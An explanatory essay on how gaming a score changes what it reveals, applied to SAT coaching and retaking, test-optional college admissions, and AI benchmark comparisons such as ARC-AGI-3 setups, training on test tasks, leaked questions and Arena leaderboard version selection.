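A platform that lowers λ reduces the score's exposure to gaming but increases trust. When λ is above 1, natural style explains more of the variation in scores than quality does, and trust rises faster than exposure falls.

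Suppose instead that a fixed number of places go to the highest scores, whether or not anyone trusts the scores. A creator's incentive to add sensationalism then depends on how far an extra unit moves her up the ranking. It adds λ points to her score, and the standard deviation of scores is √(1 + λ²), so it moves her up by λ/√(1 + λ²) standard deviations. If each standard deviation is worth 1 to her, she also adds λ/√(1 + λ²) units of sensationalism.

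| Weight of sensationalism (λ) | Trust (β) | Gaming when scores set prices | Gaming when scores set ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use different rewards, so only the changes within each column are meaningful. When scores set prices, cutting λ from 3 to 1 raises gaming from 0.30 to 0.50, and a further cut reduces it. When scores set ranks, each cut in λ reduces gaming. Scores move closer together as λ falls, so each point is worth more places, but not enough to make up for the smaller number of points.

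Where the reform increases gaming, creators waste more effort, but readers of the score are still better informed. In this example informativeness equals trust, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.50 as λ falls from 3 to 1.

The model of Immorlica and colleagues fits the second case because only the top post wins. When tricks take more effort in the model, posts contain fewer of them, but quality also falls.

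Gans and Kominers also find that whether gaming helps to sort people by quality depends on the shape of the rewards, which they summarise in a *prize-curvature index*. They find that in some markets a perfect metric would sort people worse than one that people can game.

The curvature of rewards can matter because it affects who games most. Suppose scores also contain luck with a variance of 1, which no reform can remove. Without gaming, informativeness is 0.50. If rewards rise more and more steeply towards the top, as when the first few posts in a feed get most of the views, creators who know that they are good have the most to gain from extra points. Suppose gaming adds one point to a creator's score for each unit of quality. Differences in quality then count double while luck counts as before, so informativeness rises to 0.80. Banning tricks would return it to 0.50.

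If the largest reward instead goes to creators who just meet a low threshold, weaker creators have more reason to game. If creators add half a point for each unit *lower* their quality is, informativeness falls to 0.20.

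## SAT coaching, family income and what scores predict

American college applicants from richer families tend to know more and to buy more coaching, so quality and gaming may rise together in the main admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, as they can in online posts. People who say that these tests favour the rich may mean that richer students score higher, that they buy more preparation, or that their scores overstate how well they will do at college. Only the last of these would muddle the scores. Richer students could score higher because they went to better schools and learned more, and coaching that adds no points does not distort scores.

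Students from richer families tend to score higher on the SAT. *Socioeconomic Status and the Relationship between the SAT® and Freshman GPA* (Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues, 2009) puts the correlation between SAT scores and socioeconomic status at 0.42. If scores have a standard deviation of 200 points on the present scale of 400 to 1600, students whose families are one standard deviation above average in status will score, on average, 84 points above the mean. *The Role of Admissions Test Scores, Socioeconomic Status, and High School Grades* (Zwick, 2012) notes that critics have blamed this link on the content of the tests or on unequal access to coaching. Coaching can explain much of the link only if it raises scores by a lot.

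### How many points coaching adds

Some coaching companies have claimed to raise scores by more than 100 points on average. Derek Briggs, a doctoral student who had studied their claims, told Education Week in 2001 that "a gain is different from an effect." Many students score higher on a second attempt without taking a course, and those who pay for one may already be more ambitious.

Researchers estimate the effect of coaching by comparing coached students with similar uncoached students. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used a national survey of more than 4,000 people who took the SAT in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended courses outside school. It estimated that coaching added 13 to 18 points in mathematics, according to Briggs's *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*. The College Board, which owns the SAT, sponsored the survey, but Briggs found similar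 effects using government data.

Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, repeated the exercise for students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Their best evidence comes from 1,552 students who had also taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test. The table shows, in SAT points, how far students who took a commercial course were ahead of the rest.

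| | Mathematics | Verbal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on the PSAT | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Lead on the SAT | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| Estimated effect of coaching | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Most of the coached students' lead on the SAT was already there on the PSAT. Domingue and Briggs matched each coached student with a similar uncoached one and estimated effects of up to 15 points in mathematics and 9 in verbal, though the verbal effects were not statistically significant. The estimate was higher for students who had not taken the PSAT, at about 30 points in total, but without an earlier score it is harder to rule out that the coached students were already better at such tests.

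Critics of the SAT can cite larger score increases. FairTest's *Redux* describes a course in which Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor, gave 34 students 20 hours of lessons and at least seven hours of individual tutoring. Their mathematics scores rose by an average of 78 points. This is a gain in Briggs's sense, from a small group with one dedicated teacher, so it is weak evidence about ordinary courses. Still, intensive tutoring may well work better than the average course in a national survey.

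In the survey, coaching added 24 points in total for students in the top quarter of socioeconomic status and only 7 for everyone else. Domingue and Briggs had no data on what each family paid, but they suspect that richer families buy better courses. Richer families are also more likely to buy coaching. Of the coached students, 56% went to private schools, compared with 43% of the others.

In one analysis, the students whose backgrounds made them most likely to take a course gained 72 points in mathematics and 65 in verbal, while those least likely to take one lost points. These figures are too erratic to take literally, because there were few uncoached students to compare with the students most likely to take a course. But if something like this is true, gaming varies much more between students than an average effect of 17 points suggests.

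Even so, coaching cannot account for most of the income gap in scores. If it raised the score of every student in the top quarter by 24 points and nobody else's, it would add 24 points to the gap. A correlation of 0.42 between status and scores implies that students one standard deviation above average in status score 168 points higher, on average, than students one standard deviation below.

### Taking the test again

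Students can also raise their scores by taking the test more than once. About three-quarters of the four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only an applicant's highest score. Most of these use the *superscore*, which combines her best result on each section across test dates.

Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, measured how much retaking the SAT helps. People pay too much attention to the first digits of a number, so a student who scores 1490 is more likely to try again than one who scores 1500, although the two are otherwise almost identical. They compared students on either side of each round number to separate the effect of retaking from the ambition of those who choose to retake. Their data covered about 12 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014, when the maximum score was 2400.

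The second score was 46 points higher than the first on average, but the superscore rose by 90 because it keeps a student's lucky results and drops the unlucky ones. The 90-point gain is equivalent to about 60 points on today's scale, more than three times the effect of a typical course. A college would learn more about applicants by averaging two attempts than by looking at one, but taking the best results rewards them for making more attempts.

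54% of students retook the test, and low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to do so than high-income students. If everyone gained 60 points from retaking, this difference would widen the score gap between the two groups by about 13 points. The true figure is probably smaller because low-income students who did retake the test gained more than richer ones.

### Unfair to applicants, nearly harmless to colleges

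Unequal gains like these destroy a larger share of the information in scores when natural scores vary less. If half of all test-takers gain 30 points and the rest gain nothing, the gains have a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose natural scores have a standard deviation of 200 among all test-takers and 70 among the applicants to one selective college. If gains are unrelated to natural scores, the share of information lost is the variance of the gains divided by the total variance.

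| Who gains | Average gain | Standard deviation of gains | Loss among all test-takers | Loss at one selective college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half gain 30 points | 15 | 15 | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Half gain 60 points | 30 | 30 | 2.2% | 15.5% |
| Four-fifths gain 40 points | 32 | 16 | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The first row is a generous estimate of coaching, and the second is roughly what Goodman and colleagues found for retaking. The last row is probably closer to retaking at a selective college, because students with higher first scores retake more often, except at the very top, and gain less when they do. The gains in that row are more equal, so the loss is only a third as large as in the second. The losses should be smaller still if the students who gain most would have scored well anyway, as coached students' higher PSAT scores suggest.

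Coaching can be very unfair even when the loss is only 4.4%. Suppose the selective college admits the top-scoring 10% of its applicants, and coaching has raised the scores of half of all applicants by 30 points. Suppose also that the coached and uncoached applicants are equally good on average. The college then admits 13.6% of the coached applicants but only 6.4% of the others, so coaching more than doubles an applicant's chances.

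Coaching barely lowers the natural scores of the students the college admits, from 123 points above the average applicant's to 120. Most of the uncoached applicants who lose their places are replaced by people who are almost as good. An admissions office can therefore truthfully say that scores predict very well, even though some applicants miss out on a place because they could not afford a course.

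### Do richer students do worse at the same score?

If coaching inflates richer students' scores, a poorer student with the same score should be better prepared and get better grades at college. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, looked for this difference among 14,620 students who entered college between 2017 and 2023. The students attended several of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford).

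Friedman and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from low-income families had first-year grade averages 0.04 points lower than the others, on a 4.0 scale. Students whose parents had not been to college had averages 0.07 points lower. Students from less advantaged high schools did about as well as everyone else. All these comparisons adjust for high-school grades and other characteristics.

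In the study's data, another 100 SAT points predict a grade average about 0.105 points higher. If coaching had inflated richer students' scores by 24 points and poorer students' scores not at all, poorer students should have earned grades about 0.025 points higher than richer students with the same score. The estimate for low-income students is −0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.026, which rules out an advantage of that size unless something else was lowering their grades.

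That proviso matters because several things could hide score inflation. Poorer students may have to take jobs or arrive at college without courses that their classmates took at school. Selection may also hide inflation. If a college accepts a poorer applicant with a score of 1400 but accepts a richer one with that score only if she has other strengths, the richer students it enrols at that score will be unusually good in other ways.

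Luck in the scores also hides some inflation. Suppose richer students' natural scores are 100 points higher on average, and luck accounts for a tenth of the variance in each group. A poorer student with 1400 is more likely to have had a good day than a richer student with the same score, so her expected score on another day is 10 points lower than his. If richer students' scores were inflated by 11 points, the two effects would cancel out and the comparison would show no difference. But 10 points correspond to a difference of only about 0.01 in college grades, so luck alone does not explain the gap that Friedman and colleagues found.

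The comparison therefore shows that scores do not understate how well poorer students will do at these colleges. It is weaker evidence that coaching adds nothing to richer students' scores, but a college that wants to predict grades needs only the first claim to be true.

At the University of California, whose campuses are much less exclusive, a task force of the Academic Senate (2020) found that test scores predicted first-year grades better than high-school grades did, and helped to predict success in every demographic group. Test scores explained more of the variance in grades and graduation among low-income students, and among those whose parents had not been to college, than among other students. This is consistent with coaching varying most among the rich, but it does not show that richer students' scores are muddled, because scores will also explain more of the variance in any group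 whose scores are more spread out.

### Is the score mostly a measure of background?

Another objection is that scores predict college grades partly because they reflect family background. The economist Jesse Rothstein makes it in *UC Regents Should Consider All Evidence and Options* (Kurlaender, Reber and Rothstein 2020), a reply to the task force. Family background affects how well students do at college, so in a statistical model that includes test scores but not background, the scores pick up some of background's effect. Rothstein argues that the SAT thus "launders" information about family background, which the university would never openly count against a poor applicant. Saul Geiser, another critic of the task force, called the problem omitted variable bias.

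Rothstein found in data from the 1990s that the SAT predicted much less once he adjusted for students' backgrounds, while high-school grades kept most of their predictive power. The study of Ivy-Plus colleges shows a similar pattern. With scores and high-school grades in the same model, another 100 SAT points predict a first-year GPA 0.17 points higher. Adjusting for background and other admissions data cuts that difference by 37%, to 0.105 points. The same adjustment cuts the figure for high-school grades by only 8%.

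SAT scores still predict college grades substantially among students from similar backgrounds. At Ivy-Plus colleges, such students with a perfect SAT score had a first-year GPA 0.43 points higher than those who scored 1200. The difference between students with high-school GPAs of 4.0 and 3.2, an equally large gap among applicants, was less than 0.1 points.

The largest study of the question, *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* (2012), by Paul Sackett and colleagues, covered 143,606 students at 110 colleges and found that background mattered even less. Adding SAT scores to high-school grades improved predictions of college grades, and adjusting for socioeconomic status hardly changed the improvement. The same was true in University of California data from earlier research. A follow-up, *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Freshman Grade Relationships*, found much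 the same for men, women and different racial groups. The College Board, which Sackett advises, paid for the 2012 study, and this is a reason for caution. However, the Ivy-Plus study had other funders and also found that scores predict well among students from similar backgrounds.

Part of the disagreement may come from which background factors researchers adjust for. Adjusting for race and type of high school as well as parents' status will reduce the SAT's predictive power more than adjusting for parents' status alone. It may also remove real differences in preparation, if some schools teach more than others.

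Rothstein's argument also fits badly with the idea that coaching produces the income gap in scores. Family background can add to the SAT's predictive power only if richer students, who score higher, also get better grades at college. If their higher scores came mainly from coaching, they would do no better at college than their poorer classmates. The two views are compatible if colleges favour richer students too, and Rothstein does think that some aspects of college life favour them. But he mainly objects to using accurate information in a way he considers unfair, which is a different problem from coaching making scores less accurate.

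His second objection is that selection makes high-school grades look like worse predictors than they are. The University of California weights high-school grades heavily, so a student with poor grades gets in only if something else about her is impressive. Such students do better than their grades suggest. Friedman and colleagues reply that this would not affect their comparison if those other strengths were related to scores and grades in the same way, but that seems unlikely at a university that weights grades more heavily than scores.

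Rothstein also cites Zachary Bleemer's study of students with low SAT scores whom the university admitted because they ranked near the top of their high schools. These students were more likely to graduate, and earned more early in their careers, than similar students who just missed the cut-off. This is good evidence that they benefited from attending a selective university, but it doesn't show that their scores were poor predictors, because the study didn't compare them with higher-scoring classmates.

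High-school grades are better predictors in less selective settings. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth of the University of Chicago pointed to her own study, which found that high-school grades predicted college graduation more strongly and consistently than ACT scores. Her sample included students from all kinds of high schools, before colleges had selected among them. High-school grades, unlike a three-hour test, reflect whether students turn up and hand in work, and graduating from college depends heavily on both.

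### Gaming grades and essays

A college that stops using test scores has to rely more on the rest of the application, which applicants and their schools can also game. Teachers can give everyone higher grades, but grade averages usually stop at 4.0. Friedman and colleagues suggest that students bunching at this limit may be one reason high-school grades predict so little at Ivy-Plus colleges.

Unequal inflation would muddle grades even without a limit. The California task force found that grading standards varied greatly between high schools, and it partly blamed grade inflation for grades becoming less predictive since its last review. Rothstein disputes how much this matters. In his data, grades predicted college results equally well whether he compared students from different schools or from the same school. If some schools had graded much more generously than others, grades should have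 been less accurate for comparing students from different schools. However, his data were from the 1990s, and the task force was worried about changes since 2007.

Gaming is harder to measure in essays, recommendations and lists of activities, because no audit test exists for them. Family income clearly shapes them. In 2021, AJ Alvero and colleagues analysed essays from about 60,000 applicants to the University of California and found that essay content was more strongly correlated with household income than SAT scores were. As with the SAT, this correlation does not show that the essays mislead anyone.

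There is better evidence on the non-academic parts of an application as a whole. Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?* (2025) quotes work by Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman on why Ivy-Plus colleges favour applicants from rich families. These applicants benefit from preferences for the children of alumni, the weight that colleges put on non-academic credentials, and the recruitment of athletes. None of these three factors is associated with greater success after college, and some are associated with less, whereas SAT and ACT scores strongly predict success. This suggests that non-academic credentials at these colleges overstate richer applicants' prospects in a way that test scores do not seem to.

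The California task force feared that the state's Smarter Balanced school test, a possible replacement for the SAT, would predict less well once applicants had a reason to prepare for it. Rothstein and Michal Kurlaender expected it to predict better, because students would take it more seriously and, since it covers the state curriculum, would prepare by learning what they were supposed to learn anyway. Frankel and Kartik's result supports the task force only if the preparation is gaming. Neither side had evidence from a high-stakes version of the test.

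### Why a college would decline a score

Many colleges have made test scores optional. In 2019, a third of the more than 900 colleges that accepted the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require scores. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when many students could not sit the tests, the share reached 95%. Most colleges kept the policy afterwards, and the University of California stopped considering scores at all. By March 2025, eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced that they would require scores again.

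Colleges often say that making test scores optional helps them admit a more diverse class. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, find this puzzling because a college that sees a score can always give it little weight or adjust it for an applicant's circumstances. They show that a college could get any result it gets with optional scores by requiring them instead. It could ask each applicant whether she would have preferred to withhold her score, and promise to ignore it if she says yes. Applicants would have the same chances of admission, and so the same reasons to prepare and apply. The college would be no worse off, and could probably find a better use for the extra information.

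The argument still works even if preparation is hidden and much easier for some students than others. So unequal coaching, the usual complaint against the SAT, is not in itself a reason for a college to avoid seeing scores.

Applicants with the best scores will submit them, so a college that cannot keep such promises will think less of those who don't. The best of the remaining applicants then have a reason to submit theirs too, and so on until almost everyone does. But 43% of students who used the Common Application in 2022–23 submitted no score, so many of them must have expected colleges to treat a missing score fairly leniently.

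A college might prefer not to see some applicants' scores for several reasons. Having to take the test may deter some people from applying, although low-income students can take it for free. Admissions officers may give scores more weight than the college wants. The college may also want to use optional scores to improve its ranking, since its average score rises when weaker applicants withhold theirs. A review by Susan Dynarski and colleagues found that making scores optional had done little for diversity before the pandemic but may have helped colleges in the rankings.

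*Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) explains test-optional policies as a response to social pressure. A college dislikes making decisions that outsiders, such as politicians or its own students, would object to. Outsiders judge each decision by the information available to them, which does not include withheld scores.

Suppose a college wants to admit three fencers with scores of 30, 50 and 80 out of 100, but the public thinks it should admit only people who score at least 50. If the scores are visible, the public will object to admitting the fencer who scored 30. If none of the three submits a score, the public knows only that such fencers average about 53, so it won't object to admitting any of them.

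Hiding scores can also help a college reject applicants. In another of their examples, a college wants applicants from New Jersey only if they score above 55, but the public would accept anyone above 25. With compulsory scores, the college might compromise at 40 and face complaints about rejecting applicants who scored between 25 and 40. With optional scores, it can treat a missing score as a 40, so that applicants below 40 submit nothing, and reject them all. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those applicants average 20, so the public agrees with rejecting them. The college could raise the bar to 50, where the average would be 25, without complaints.

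Optional scores therefore help the kinds of applicant that the college likes more than the public does, and hurt the kinds it likes less. In the model, the public never gains from making scores optional. The model could explain why a college would want to hide some scores even if the test were perfectly informative, but it only describes how colleges might behave, and the rankings would also give them a reason to hide scores. The model also suggests that the Supreme Court's 2023 ban on considering race could lead some colleges to abandon scores, because a college that wants more students from a lower-scoring group can no longer favour them directly.

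### Who withholds a score

*Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025) used a laboratory experiment to study how applicants decide whether to report their test scores. In each of 50 rounds, every participant received a private number, representing a test score, and a public number, representing the rest of the application, which tended to be higher when the score was higher. A computer playing the college used an undisclosed rule to fill in missing scores, then admitted the half of the applicants with the highest estimated totals.

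When the computer treated missing scores harshly, 22% of participants with the lowest private number reported it, compared with 94% of those with the highest. Among participants with the same middling private number, the share reporting it fell from 90% of those with the weakest public number to 21% of those with the strongest, because an average score can only weaken an application that already looks impressive.

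Chen and Jin then simulated 16 versions of an optional policy. Compulsory scores produced a better-prepared and more diverse class than 11 of them, and refusing all scores did worst on both measures. The other five produced a somewhat more diverse but less prepared class than compulsory scores did, because some participants with strong public numbers underestimated the penalty for withholding their scores. These results assume that the score is a good measure of ability. When Chen and Jin made it very noisy and less informative than the college's other information, optional scores could again increase diversity.

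The Ivy-Plus records suggest that real applicants also withhold low scores. Students admitted without submitting a score earned about the same first-year grades as classmates with an SAT score just below 1300, which is far lower than most students at these colleges submit. But some applicants withhold scores that would have helped them. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted when they reported their scores. Selective colleges judge a score in light of the applicant's background, but disadvantaged applicants often do not know that a 1400 may count for more coming from them than from a richer student.

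## AI benchmarks and leaderboards when developers prepare differently

AI models often take the same test under different conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that resemble simple video games, a model gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). OpenAI's model therefore ranks above Anthropic's if we compare their best published results, but below it if we compare their results with the standard setup.

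ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a set of tasks for comparing AI models. Every model has had some preparation for tests, so nobody can observe an unprepared score. The natural action, η, is therefore the score a model would get with the same preparation as its rivals, and gaming, g, is what any extra preparation adds.

Developers can train a model on the kind of task in a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions. They can also include the benchmark's own questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose. They can tune the test setup to one model, or submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

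### Is an adapted setup gaming?

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many moves, so a model's result depends on what information it retains between them. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at different levels of reasoning effort.

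| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted setup also took less money at every level of effort, so it did not buy the extra points with more computing.

Other models gain from adaptation too. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that Sol scored low because the official setup discarded its reasoning. With the two settings on, Sol scored 38.3% against Opus 5's official 30.2%, The Decoder reported. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, later reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' setup. Strands was testing its own product, but the result suggests that Sol's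 lead over Opus 5 came from unequal preparation.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers settings fair if the developer did not design them for the test and every customer can use them. He accepts that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

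His rule works well for a customer who will run the model with its memory settings on, because the adapted score is closer to what she will get and the standard score is too low. It works less well for someone ranking models, who needs each rival to have an equally good setup. A shared setup does not guarantee this either, because it disadvantages a model trained to rely on reasoning that the setup throws away. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is the least useful option. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, encourages that comparison by giving only the 99.9% in its introduction. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

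Giving every model an adapted setup would remove much of the difference in preparation, but it could also make the test so easy that it no longer separates the models. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup and only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. An equal boost causes this pooling at the top when a test has a maximum score.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

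### Training on the test's task

Preparation during training is harder to see than a test setup. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 models on two then-influential benchmarks, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of multi-step school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models whose initial training used the same amount of computing.

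Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two groups. The newer models had apparently received most of this preparation already.

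Two further experiments support that explanation. When only some of the older models received the extra training, they gained a lead much like the one newer models had shown. The lead disappeared once the rest received the same training.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead when the options were not listed and the test measured which answer a model gave the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead. When they removed the options from MMLU, the newer models lost their lead there. Memorised questions would not explain this pattern, since the questions stayed the same. The newer models were better at the multiple-choice format but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

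Giving the models equal extra training changed their ranking as well as their scores. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of training compute had an R² of 0.63 before the extra training and 0.95 after it. R² is the same whichever quantity we predict, so the scores became much more informative about compute. However, compute is only a rough proxy for quality, because a developer with better methods can train a better model with the same amount.

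Giving every model extra preparation can reduce the score differences caused by unequal preparation, because practice has diminishing returns. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a score, and every 10,000 practice questions add half of the points still available. Half of the models have seen no practice questions and half have seen 30,000. If a tester then gives every model 40,000 more, the gap between the two groups' gains from practice shrinks from 17.5 points to about 1.1.

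| | Gain of unpractised models | Gain of practised models | Average gain | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before equal training | 0 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 0.57 |
| After equal training | 18.8 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 0.997 |

The informativeness calculation here assumes that natural actions have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to practice. Average gaming more than doubles, yet the scores become almost perfectly informative because everybody's gaming is close to the maximum. Giving everyone the same small amount of training would help much less, which is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist on a sufficient amount. They compare their remedy to the response to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of trying to ban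 it.

Whether this preparation is gaming depends on the skill it teaches. Learning to pick option A, B, C or D adds nothing to a model's knowledge of history, but practice with 600,000 mathematics problems may well make it better at mathematics, which would benefit a customer who uses the model without training it further. Testing models after equal training measures what they could do with further training, so it is most useful to someone who plans to provide that training.

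Developers also openly prepare models for a test's tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks training text by its similarity to benchmark examples and keeps about the top tenth.

### Who chooses the practice questions?

The choice of practice material can itself favour some models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

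Their alternative needs no separate training set. They first train a model on a single question with a known answer to teach it the format. They then have it answer each benchmark question many times and reward it for agreeing with its most common answer. The choice of the first question changed accuracy by less than one point.

Wang and Heckel gave the same preparation to the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, those versions led the original model by 27 points on average. Most of that lead disappeared after equal preparation. Some of the 27 points may reflect differences in how the published papers ran their tests, but the same pattern appeared with smaller models and other benchmarks.

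The DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept their advantage. This is evidence that equal preparation does not make all models look the same.

Because practising on a benchmark's own questions sounds like the problem it is meant to solve, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The models did almost equally well there, so they had learned the type of task and not just the individual questions. A harder limitation is that outsiders can rarely retrain the leading commercial models this way, so equal preparation works best for models that developers publish in full.

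### Leaked questions and fresh ones

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a model may have seen a benchmark's exact questions. Searching the training data for identical text misses paraphrases and other near-copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews research on such leaks, adds that test material can also reach a model through datasets derived from the benchmark.

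The best-known check for leaked questions is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because models have long since mastered the problems. It compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new test of matching style and difficulty whose questions no model could have seen. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops.

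GSM1k served as a check on GSM8K, much as a low-stakes audit test does for a school test, and it measured the difference in scores for each model instead of only the average. But it could detect only preparation that doesn't carry over to new questions. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems keeps its advantage when the questions are new, so the small drops on GSM1k are compatible with the 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to task training.

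Some developers screen their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Screening is good practice, but it can make a ranking less accurate if only some developers do it. Suppose leaked questions add 8 points to every model's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If half of the developers then remove those questions from their training data, average inflation falls to 4 points, but their models now score 8 points below unscreened models of equal quality.

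Fresh questions avoid this problem because no developer can gain from memorised answers. A private test set works the same way until its questions leak. A leak to one developer may damage the ranking more than a leak to all of them.

ARC Prize says that nobody can memorise the games in ARC-AGI-3, because it keeps some of them hidden, but entrants can still prepare for the type of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private questions of an older test, ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this rise. But the entrants had built their systems for this competition, so the result is much stronger evidence of how well a system can do with specialised preparation than of how it would do on unrelated problems.

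Developers can also learn from a private test without seeing its answers, because each score they get back for a model shows them a little more about what the test rewards. BAITBENCH counts repeated use of the same hidden questions as another route for leaks. The simplest way to exploit these scores is to submit many versions and keep the one that scores highest.

### Many versions on one leaderboard

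Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many versions in private and published only one. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on Arena. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so both sides of the dispute that followed had something at stake.

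Even identical models get different scores, because different voters judge them on different requests. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two copies. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but the leaderboard still ranks the luckier copy higher, so a developer can benefit from submitting a model more than once.

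The margins of error in this experiment were about ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, luck has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of several equally good versions would then gain the following amounts from luck, on average.

| Versions tested | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 9 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

A 22-point gain matters when models' scores are close. In early 2026, the top model on Arena led the 20th-place model by about 56 points, which means it would win only 58% of votes between the two.

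These figures lie between those of the two sides. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers' simulation conflated picking a better version with picking a lucky one. Arena has a point, because luck with a standard deviation of 11 points could not produce a gain of 50 from twenty versions. Most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

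Arena also says that the gain from luck disappears as new votes come in. The gain does shrink, but how fast depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If luck raises a model's score by 22 points over 3,000 private votes, and Arena keeps those votes and adds 2,000 new ones, about 13 of the points remain. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected gain is zero immediately.

Arena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is reasonable if voters reward the qualities that users need. But developers can also select for whatever pleases voters, and new votes won't correct that choice because voters will reward the same qualities again. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In a later post, Willison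 complained that Arena's reply to the paper ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

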